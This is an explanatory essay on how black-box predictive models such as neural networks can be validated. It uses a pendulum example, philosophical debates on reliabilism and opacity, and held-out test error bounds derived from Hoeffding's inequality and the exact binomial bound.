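# What evidence can validate a black-box predictive model

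## What separates a black-box model from a white-box model

A predictive model is a rule that uses what someone can observe about a case to estimate something they can't yet observe, such as tomorrow's rain, the disease behind a scan, or the time a weight on a string takes to swing back. In a white-box model, the steps from input to output are explicit, and a person can understand them as reasons why the output should be right. In a black-box or opaque model, anyone who has the parameters (the stored numbers that fix the model's behaviour) can compute the output, but nobody can explain from them why it should be right. Neural networks are the usual example. Validation means gathering evidence that a model is accurate enough for a stated use, and for a black-box model most of that evidence has to come from outside the model's own steps.

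### One pendulum, two models

A pendulum one metre long takes 2.006 seconds to swing out and back, according to the textbook formula T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g = 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation is short. Gravity pulls the weight back towards its lowest point with a turning force of −mgL sin θ, where m is the mass and θ the angle from the vertical. Newton's second law sets this equal to mL² times the angular acceleration. The mass cancels, which leaves

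d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

No combination of elementary functions solves the pendulum's equation of motion, so the textbook replaces sin θ with θ, which is nearly equal to it when the angle is small and measured in radians. The simplified equation describes a regular oscillation whose period is 2π√(L/g) regardless of how wide the swing is.

Replacing sin θ with θ also causes the formula's error, as anyone who follows the derivation can see. Since sin θ is smaller than θ, the real restoring force is weaker than the assumed one, and a widely swinging pendulum is slower than the formula predicts. Keeping sin θ gives the exact period, T = 4√(L/g) · K(sin(θ₀/2)), where θ₀ is the release angle and K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, a standard function that a computer evaluates numerically. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the error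 of the simple formula above 0.1% once the release angle passes 7°, and above 0.5% past 16°. At 90° the predicted period is 15.3% too short, so the true period is 18% longer than predicted, or 2.368 seconds for the one-metre pendulum. Small errors also accumulate with each swing. At 45° the error is only 3.84%, but Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, calculated that after about 13 swings the predicted pendulum is half a period out of step with the real one.

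The derivation of the pendulum formula shows that it holds only for small swings. Galileo watched a swinging chandelier and concluded that the period doesn't depend on the width of the swing, which is approximately true for small swings but false in general. Someone who had the formula without its derivation would have no more reason than Galileo to expect it to fail for wide swings.

Suppose someone times a few thousand small pendulum swings and trains a neural network to predict the period from the length and the release angle. Within the range of the data, the network may well match the formula to the accuracy of a stopwatch. But its parameters don't indicate the angle, whether 10° or any other, at which its predictions stop being accurate.

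Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, ran a closely related experiment. They trained a standard network on 1,000 pendulum states, each an angle and an angular velocity between −2 and 2 (2 radians is about 115°), to predict how the state changes from moment to moment. The training answers contained slight noise. The network's error was about the size of that noise on new states from the same range, but its accuracy fell quickly on states outside it, first up to one and a half times the range and then up to twice. The training range covered more than half of a full sine wave, so the data should have been enough to identify the true equation, but ordinary training doesn't favour that equation over other curves that pass through the same points.

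### What a network computes

A neural network is an algorithm, and the arithmetic it performs is fully known. The inputs, here an angle and a velocity, go to a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a stored number, adds up the products and one further stored number, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that maps any value into the range from −1 to 1. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and the last layer combines what it receives into the output. This calculation from input to output is called the forward pass. A network with two inputs, two layers of 20 units and two outputs has 522 stored numbers, called parameters, and needs 480 multiplications per prediction, which a person could do on paper in a weekend.

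Training sets the parameters, which start as random numbers. A program runs the forward pass on cases with known answers and measures the gap between output and answer. It then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would widen or narrow that gap, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that narrows it, and repeats the process. In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) trained their networks for 1,000 passes over the data. Gravity affects this process only through the known answers.

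A black-box model lacks an account of why its result should match the world. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that networks are fully transparent as mathematics, since every weight can be inspected even when there are billions, but points out that nobody can in general translate the mathematics into statements about the thing the network predicts. In a simple linear regression, each coefficient belongs to a named quantity, so a reader can see the relation at once. In the pendulum formula, g and L are measurable quantities, whereas the network's 312th weight does not represent any particular quantity. With only two inputs, one could plot the whole function and recognise a sine curve inside the trained range, but the plot would give no reason to expect the sine curve to continue outside it. Most networks in use also have far too many inputs to plot.

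### The different things people call a black box

A model can be opaque because it is too complex to understand, because a company or state keeps it secret, or because its users lack technical training. Jenna Burrell drew these distinctions in 2016, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) takes them up. Disclosure ends secrecy and a course in statistics helps untrained users, but neither addresses complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because it is secret. Its documentation indicates that it is simple enough for people to understand, but outsiders can't see it.

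It helps to distinguish an opaque model from black-box access, which means being able to see only a model's inputs and outputs. A visitor to a website that calculates pendulum periods has black-box access, even though the model itself is white-box. A large network can be opaque even to an engineer who has all its weights. Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same outward behaviour, so an observer can't determine the arrangement from the behaviour alone.

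Philosophers mostly start from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. His 2009 definition, quoted by Greif in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person doesn't then know every element of it that matters for knowing the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity is then a relation between a process and a knower, so the same model can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to cases where the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps in time to make it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity doesn't come from the knower's limits. The dispute changes little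 for a tester, who has to work without the missing knowledge whatever the cause of the opacity.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks Humphreys runs several things together, and separates three levels at which a system can be transparent:

- **Algorithm.** Someone knows the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- **Code.** Someone understands how the program as written carries out those rules.
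- **Run.** Someone knows what happened on a particular occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics and corrupt its data, and no reading of the algorithm or the code would reveal it.

A model can have one of these kinds of transparency without having another. Humphreys held that breaking a process into acceptable steps would make it transparent, but Creel replies that one can always trace a program's steps. In a small network, one can follow every unit's response to an image and predict the classification, and still not know why the classification is right or how much each unit contributed. We know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm that training produced. Duede reads Creel's scheme more strictly and counts deep networks as opaque at the level of code too, since it is unclear how the weights implement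 whatever rule they follow. Creel illustrates the problem with the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists there were considering deep learning for the sorting, which would leave nobody able to reconstruct why a given collision was discarded.

A model built from explicit principles isn't necessarily a white box. Climate models start from physics, but over the years programmers add local fixes that make the program work and have no theoretical justification. Creel, following other philosophers, calls these fixes kludges. With enough kludges, the model as a whole no longer follows the algorithm on paper.

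### Grey-box models

Most models used in practice fall between black-box and white-box. Engineers in system identification, the field that builds models of dynamic systems from measurements, call a model grey-box when theory supplies part of its structure and data supply the rest. Often theory gives the form of the equation and only some constants are unknown. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) gives a nearly minimal example. A network with a single neuron outputs a value for g, the known pendulum equation uses that value to predict the swing, and training adjusts the network until the prediction fits the recorded angles. The data can change only g, which is the acceleration due to gravity, so anyone can compare the fitted value with the known 9.81 m/s².

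Other grey-box models leave more to the data. Claes and colleagues note that most hybrids of physics and machine learning add a physical model's output to a network's. A physics-informed network is instead trained with an added penalty for departing from a known equation. In *Physics-informed Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamics in Real Physical Systems* (2024), a plain network trained on 50 readings of a pendulum's angle made no reasonable predictions for periods without readings. The physics-informed version stayed accurate however few readings it had, and in simulation it extrapolated beyond them. It did not extrapolate in the same way with sensor data from a real pendulum. The study's hypothesis is that the equation described the real apparatus too roughly. That seems plausible, and it means that a grey-box model gets less help from theory when the theory describes the system less accurately.

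Claes and colleagues' own method requires less theory. The user specifies the shape of the network's average response to a few inputs, and training pulls the network towards that shape. On a standard artificial regression problem, they removed every training case in which one input exceeded 0.75, then tested over the full range from 0 to 1. The constrained networks lost less accuracy beyond 0.75 than the unconstrained ones, and the difference was greatest when the constraint also covered the region without data.

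Even a neural network can be a white-box model. Martius and Lampert built one whose units include sines, cosines and multiplications, and trained it so that most of its connections dropped to zero. For the pendulum, it found the correct expression and extrapolated well. They had to choose among candidate networks partly by simplicity, because a formula that only approximates the correct one can also accurately predict held-back data from the same range as the training data.

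### Validation, verification and the basic notation

Verification checks whether a program carries out the calculation its designers specified, while validation checks whether that calculation is close enough to the world. In an example of verification described by Creel, cosmologists ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed, without using any observations of the sky. Lima and Arun did some validation when they used a laser to time a pendulum made from a 0.4 kg lead cylinder and 1.5 metres of sewing thread. The periods they measured were close to the exact theoretical curve for release angles up to 90°. Older measurements by others departed from the curve above 35°, which Lima and Arun attributed to air resistance, an effect that no check of the program could have revealed.

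How accurate a model must be depends on its use. A student timing with a stopwatch makes an error of about 0.1% anyway, but in a clock the same error adds up to 86 seconds a day.

Verifying a trained network is easy but almost useless. A programmer can confirm that the software multiplies and adds correctly, but can't check it against the function that training was supposed to find, because nobody wrote that function down. The evidence for the network must therefore come almost entirely from validation. Stating what a test shows requires a few symbols, most of which Duede also uses.

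Let P be the population distribution, the probabilities with which cases turn up in the intended use. Each case is a pair (x, y) of inputs and right answer. The model is f, and f(x) is its prediction. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores how bad a prediction is, and its average over the population is the risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R(f) is the true error rate, the probability that the model errs on a new case from P. When y is a number, the evaluator must choose a tolerance τ and count an error whenever |f(x) − y| > τ. The model's reliability over P is 1 − R(f).

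A model's error rate therefore depends on the population it is applied to. For example, with no friction and a tolerance of 1%, the simple pendulum formula has a true error rate of zero if release angles are spread evenly between 0° and 20°. If they are spread evenly between 0° and 90°, the formula errs at every angle above about 23°, so its true error rate is roughly three quarters. A network that gave the same outputs would have the same two error rates, because the definition of error rate doesn't refer to how f works internally.

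Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because nobody has all of P. The cases used to set the parameters, the training set, give a flattering estimate: training chose the parameters to make the error on those cases small, and a model that merely memorised them would score perfectly. Testers therefore keep back a held-out test set of n labelled cases that play no part in training or in choosing between models, and compute

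R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This average estimates R(f) under the i.i.d. assumption, that test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A thousand swings of one pendulum on one afternoon are not independent draws from the population of all pendulums, since they share a string, a room and a timekeeper. If the cases in use come from a different distribution (distribution shift), R̂(f) estimates the error rate for the wrong population. Martius and Lampert's standard network did well on 1,000 test cases drawn from its training distribution, but that score did not show how quickly its accuracy would fall beyond 2 radians.

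## Whether reliability without a known mechanism justifies belief

A person who relies on a black-box model usually knows how often it has been right but not why. Some philosophers hold that this is enough to justify believing the next output, provided the evidence of reliability is good. Others think that a record of success, unlike a derivation such as the pendulum's, gives no reason to expect success or failure in cases that differ from the recorded ones.

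### The argument from reliability

The case for trusting opaque models starts from reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it tends to give true beliefs and not false ones. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, although she knows nothing about retinas. For models, the argument has three steps:

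1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. A process can be reliable even if nobody can explain why it works, and people can establish its reliability from outside, by comparing its outputs with the truth.
3. So a person can be justified in believing a model's output without knowing the mechanism.

Under Goldman's condition, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. If eyesight is reliable, the child's belief is justified whether or not anyone has ever tested eyesight. But this doesn't help a hospital choose between two diagnostic models. The hospital needs evidence of reliability, so validation depends mostly on the claim that people can establish a model's reliability without examining its inner workings.

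In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply the theory to computer simulations and call their version computational reliabilism. They take Humphreys's definition of opacity to mean that a process is opaque to someone who can't access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. A programmer who understands logic circuits could survey a program that prints two words on a screen, but no human could survey a large simulation in a lifetime. If justification required such a survey, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most computational science. Durán and Formanek drop the requirement and instead name four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether results hold when conditions or assumptions vary), the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge.

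Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilists also expect a person to have explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. Computational reliabilism therefore adds an internal condition to Goldman's external one, which makes it usable by someone who has to decide whether to rely on a model.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) restates the account for machine learning. In this version, reliability is a model's propensity to usually give right answers over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. A track record is evidence of this propensity, but it can mislead. Durán sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three groups. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the past success of the methods. Scientific practice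 covers how far the model embodies the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. Social assessment covers debate, replication and whether the relevant experts accept or reject the outputs. Indicators can also be negative, as with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses.

Durán's main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known relations among drugs, genes and diseases. Researchers used it in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin system that arrives at the same drug by analysing data without that biomedical knowledge. He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing the twin's result until they had fitted it into what they know about the disease and run some clinical trials.

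This account is stricter than the 2018 one. It requires a connection between the model and established knowledge, either built in beforehand or supplied afterwards, though it still doesn't require knowing the mechanism inside the model. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators, so in practice the account is more like a list of things to investigate than a pass-or-fail test.

### A face classifier with a high score

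Durán's example of accuracy without justification is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal's photo a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's, and chance would be 0.5. Durán misreads the result as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original score didn't come from overfitting.

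Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that no accepted theory connects it to the distance between someone's eyes. He says the classifier, no matter how accurate, does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal.

A reliabilist can reject the classifier on the narrower ground that nobody had shown it to be reliable for the people it might be used on. About 40% of the people in the photos were criminals, a much larger share than in any ordinary population. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. Among the 1,850 photos, it would flag about 657 criminals and 112 others, so about 85% of those flagged would be criminals. In a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal, it would flag 90 criminals and 990 others out of every 10,000 people, so about 8% of those flagged would be criminals. Still, background knowledge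 about crime and faces first gave critics a reason to doubt so high a score.

### The case for knowing the mechanism

Leo Breiman described a version of this dispute among statisticians in his 2001 paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. One culture, which he estimated included 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular kind of random process generated the data and estimates its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman objected that members of the larger culture checked whether their model fit the data and then drew conclusions about nature from its coefficients, when those conclusions were about the model. He wanted to judge models by their accuracy on data not used to fit them.

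In a published reply, David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions the data don't cover. One of his examples was how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10% would affect cancer rates. He thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman's standard can't be used to test them, since no held-out data exist for a policy nobody has tried.

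Creel argues for transparency as a way to detect artefacts, which are features of an output that come from the program or the hardware and correspond to nothing in the world. If the true answers are unavailable for comparison, an artefact can look exactly like a discovery, and someone has to inspect the algorithm, the code or the run to tell them apart. Creel also holds that inputs and outputs alone are not enough for explanation. A reliabilist can concede this, because one can be justified in believing something without being able to explain it. The argument about artefacts is harder to concede, because it concerns whether the output is true.

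In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that none of the usual grounds on which scientists rely on things fits a neural network. He begins with track records. Training can yield many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. Real data also often have fat tails, meaning extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve, and even a large test set contains only some of the possible extremes. With a transparent model, a scientist could examine the assumptions and discard the bad candidates.

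Scientists rely on instruments partly because of their track record and partly because a physical process connects each reading to the thing measured. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation passing through a gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons until there is a measurable charge. Users don't need to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of refraction. A physical process still connected the planet to the image in the eyepiece, and once astronomers had found the conditions under which it worked, it kept working in those conditions. A neural network's output is the value of a learned function, and Duede argues that no such causal process connects that output to the thing it predicts.

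A simulation has no such causal connection either. Scientists rely on it because they know which equations it solves, which numerical methods it uses, and when those methods apply. Someone could in principle do the calculations of either a simulation or a neural network by hand, but they would find no principles in the network's arithmetic whose soundness they could assess.

Trusting a network is different from trusting an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word without being able to follow the proof, but Duede thinks this is acceptable only because there is a proof and other mathematicians can examine it. He cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them, so the chain would never reach any evidence.

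Duede believes scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but on a new basis. He expects that basis to come from experimenting on networks the way scientists experiment on nature. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that he doesn't say what this basis would look like, beyond better tools for interpreting networks.

Duede's comparison with instruments and experts seems right, but his case against track records doesn't fully support his conclusion. If every error counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, a large random sample gives a good estimate of the true error rate even when the inputs have fat tails, because no single case can count for more than 1. Fat tails do cause problems when a single loss can be enormous. Underspecification matters when conditions change. Two networks with the same true error rate over a population are equally reliable over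 that population, even if they err on different cases. So Duede's argument is mostly a reason not to assume that a track record will hold under new conditions, which was also Cox's worry.

Cynthia Rudin draws a practical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019): where a lot depends on the output, people should use a model they can read. She denies that they generally have to give up accuracy to get one. When the data are tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple methods often do about as well as complex ones after sensible preparation of the data. Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, the commercial tool for estimating reoffending, which can draw on more than 130 items of information. On records from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate.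 It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check whether the court entered the right age, and a judge can see that the rules predict arrests, not crimes. Rudin also argues that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though it doesn't guarantee finding one. Her evidence is stronger for tables than for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself. If a readable model is as accurate as the opaque one, it is hard to see what could justify using the opaque one for a high-stakes decision. If it is less accurate, someone has to weigh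 its extra errors against the scrutiny lost by using the opaque model, and the Broward County result doesn't show which matters more.

### Reliable over which cases, and for whom

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 scans, 900 from adults and 100 from children, and correctly reads 882 of the adults' scans and 70 of the children's. Its success rate is 95.2% for all patients, 98% for adults and 70% for children. A nine-year-old girl with an earlier fracture is a patient and a child, but she also belongs to the class of nine-year-old girls with an earlier fracture, of whom the test set may contain two or none. A success rate for that narrow class would rest on almost no data, while the more precise rates for broader classes may not apply to her. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the generality problem for reliabilism.

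Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues summarise, proposes measuring reliability over a local range of cases that are similar enough to the one at hand, with the range wide enough to rule out accidental success. Choosing the measure of similarity this requires takes some knowledge of which features matter. For a pendulum, the derivation of the formula provides that knowledge. The mass cancels, so heavy and light weights belong in the same class, but the release angle doesn't, so narrow and wide swings have to be kept apart. Users of a neural network have to get the same knowledge from experts in the field or from further tests.

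Explicit programs can also be wrongly trusted because of a good record on a different class of cases. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket reached a higher horizontal velocity than a 16-bit number could store. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, notes that formal verification would have found the fault. Because the code was explicit, engineers could have discovered the problem before the launch, but only by checking for it.

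Even when measured on the right class of cases, a success rate describes overall performance and doesn't show whether a particular output is right. That is enough for most decisions about whether to adopt a model. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish those decisions from the case of a person who wants to contest a result. A rejected loan applicant needs information about her own application. Learning that the bank's model is 95% reliable helps her little, since she may be among the 5% it gets wrong.

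Humphreys raised a different objection. He thinks a single error can be bad enough that we should stop judging a program reliable, even if the error hardly changes its success rate. For example, a face-matching program might identify the right suspect for years and then place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán, who defends reliabilism, accepts that this is a serious challenge. He argues that such errors occur when some reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he looks for conditions under which people should suspend or revise their assessment. Giving grave errors a larger loss from the start solves part of the problem, because the risk R(f) then reflects severity as well as frequency. But an absurd error may also suggest that the model depends on features nobody intended, which casts doubt on its other outputs.

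Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism is wrong about where reliability lies, because people form the beliefs, and the same output can lead one person to a true belief and another to a false one. They discuss KIARA, a project developing robots to explore sites such as suspected bomb laboratories. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer may take it as beyond doubt, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated room. Testing the software alone therefore doesn't establish that the officer's beliefs are reliable.

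Users can also misapply an accurate model when it predicts something slightly different from what they suppose. Durán describes a model of pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate. Physicians had assumed that the model compared patients under the same conditions, but the patients in the data had not all received the same care. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would be withholding the care that may have made those scores low.

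Schmidt and Blatt also object that Durán and Formanek never say how much reliability is enough. They think the threshold should rise with the stakes, so that a medical device needs a much higher rate of true beliefs than a harmless application. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, had already conceded part of this, holding that a physician needs more than a justified belief in an output to be justified in acting on it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* also separates justified belief from justified action, and proposes surrounding the model with robust human procedures where its use needs a moral justification.

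Most users can't assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers, who would receive a description of the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and the measures they have taken. Following Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), they hold that an assessor needs some knowledge of the inner workings to have an idea of where errors could arise. They therefore think computational reliabilism can't avoid questions of transparency altogether.

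Grote and colleagues have a more basic doubt about computational reliabilism, because two of its four sources of evidence, the history of implementations and expert knowledge, assume a field with settled standards for judging models. Machine learning often unsettles those standards. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree, for example, about how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's risk estimate, so expert approval can't show that the estimate deserves it. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose what it was meant to provide. This is a good objection to appeals to expert acceptance. It has less force against comparing outputs with known answers, which requires a fair sample and correct labels but no prior agreement about how far to trust models.

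### Explicit models need evidence too

A white-box model has to be tested against measurements just as a neural network does, because a derivation is not enough to justify belief. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system to be true. (They call such a proof "verification", a much stronger standard than checking a program's code.) A model of groundwater may follow from sound physics, but it also needs values for the rock between the boreholes, which nobody has measured. Several different models can give the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other. Agreement with observations therefore gives a model only partial support.

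A model that people can understand also isn't necessarily true. Breiman gave the example of choosing five variables out of 30 for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and several may fit the data almost equally well while using different variables. Someone reading one of these equations would understand it easily, but would come away with a different view of what matters than someone reading another.

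In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the understanding people can get from a model is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. She compares two opaque networks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs. The link is strong for the first because medicine has a great deal of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. No comparable evidence connects facial features with sexual orientation. Sullivan is writing about understanding, but her distinction also applies to belief, and it explains what is wrong with the criminal-face classifier better than the classifier's opacity does.

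Doboszewski and Elder reach a related conclusion about images of black holes. Astronomers want to use machine learning to produce these images because data arrive faster than they can analyse them. The 2019 image, for example, came from observations made in 2017. Doboszewski and Elder trace the additional problems they find in some of these proposals to the opacity and bias of the hot plasma simulations the work depends on, not to the opacity of the learning methods. If the simulations misrepresent the plasma, even a perfectly readable model that depends on them would have the same fault.

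Opacity still matters alongside link uncertainty. Dermatologists know that the look of a lesion is linked to cancer, but they can't assume that an opaque network uses that link. Grote and colleagues mention models that classified diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. A derivation shows whether a white-box model uses the link, but with a black-box model people have to find out by varying the test conditions or examining the network's inside.

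### Checking outputs one at a time

Sometimes people can check a model's output directly, so they don't need the model to be reliable or transparent. Duede uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they establish that it is true. If a network contributes only to discovery, its opacity doesn't weaken the result.

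One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time on knots held back from training, compared with 25% for guessing. They then identified the three inputs that most affected the network's performance. They used these to formulate a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, corrected it, and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network had been right only 40% of the time.

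Duede's other case concerns earthquakes. A network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers found that three known physical quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. A theory that uses these quantities has to be justified by its own physics and its own success in prediction. The network was useful here because it indicated that better prediction was possible. Even this didn't require a complex model, since Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's score with a two-parameter model in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019).

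People wrote the proof in the knot case, but the same holds if a model writes it. If the proof is in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof or how often the model is wrong. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A mathematician has to check a proof written in ordinary prose, but can then believe the theorem without knowing the model's error rate.

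A proof contains everything needed to check it, and checking it is generally much easier than finding it. Most predictions lack both features. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't contain the evidence needed to check it, and by the time that evidence is available, a farmer has already decided whether to harvest. A biopsy might show whether a model read a scan correctly, but a hospital that performed a biopsy on every patient would have no use for the model. In other cases, acting on the prediction makes it impossible to check. If a court detains a defendant because a model predicts a new offence, nobody will find out whether he would have committed one.

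Scientists can sometimes check a black-box model's results with a second method. Doboszewski and Elder would trust machine learning for black hole images only where other methods independently check the results, and they see little need to make the networks interpretable in those settings. But such checks take time and money, and people often adopt a model because the alternatives are too slow. A user who can't check the next output has to rely on how often the model was right in earlier cases with known answers.

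## Held-out tests and the error bounds they give

A tester can bound a model's true error rate without knowing how the model works, by running it on new cases, counting the errors and applying probability theory to the count. The same results give the same bound for the pendulum formula as for a network with billions of parameters. Whether the bound is valid depends on how the tester chose the cases and whether any information about them reached the model beforehand.

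### Errors as coin flips

Suppose a hospital buys a finished model f and tests it on n randomly chosen scans from its own patients, whose diagnoses it knows. Since f doesn't change and the scans are independent draws from the population P, the errors behave like flips of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability R(f), the true error rate. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes this procedure as a game in which a learner must commit to a model before a verifier draws the test cases.

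Let Zᵢ be 1 if the model errs on case i and 0 otherwise, and write p for R(f) and p̂ for the share of errors in the test. The danger is an unlucky sample in which p̂ is lower than p by some amount t or more. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits the probability of that:

1. For any positive number λ, p − p̂ ≥ t exactly when e raised to the power λΣ(p − Zᵢ) is at least e^(λnt). A quantity that is never negative and has mean μ reaches a level a with probability at most μ/a. So the probability of the unlucky sample is at most e^(−λnt) times the mean of e^(λΣ(p − Zᵢ)).
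2. The cases are independent, so this mean is a product of n separate means, one per case. Each is at most e^(λ²/8), which Hoeffding proved for any quantity that averages zero and stays within an interval of length 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most exp(−λnt + nλ²/8). Choosing λ = 4t makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2nt²).

Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to a chosen small probability δ and solving for t gives the held-out bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

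R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that errs on 2% of the test cases then has a true error rate of at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases. A tester who also wants a lower limit replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which widens the margin for 10,000 cases to 1.4 points.

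The 95% confidence level describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. As Grote and colleagues point out, the sample the tester gets may be unrepresentative, and then the bound can be wrong. Over many tests, the bound is wrong at most one time in twenty.

The derivation doesn't depend on how f computes its output, so the bound holds for any model, however opaque. For the same reason, it can't explain why a model does well. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, remarks that it amounts to saying that a network does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Someone who only wants to predict how the model will perform doesn't need an explanation.

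The same proof doesn't work on the training data. For any fixed model, at most 5% of possible samples are badly misleading. But training uses the sample to choose a model, and may choose one for which that sample is misleading. Getting a bound from the training data alone requires further assumptions about which models training could have chosen. Holding some cases back for testing is simpler, but Grote and colleagues note that each of those cases could have helped to find a better model.

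### The exact bound, and what zero errors show

Hoeffding's bound is convenient but wasteful, because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the coin-flip probabilities themselves. If the model makes k errors in n cases, the upper bound is the largest p for which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ:

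Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n cases are errors. If the error rate were any higher, so few errors would be too improbable.

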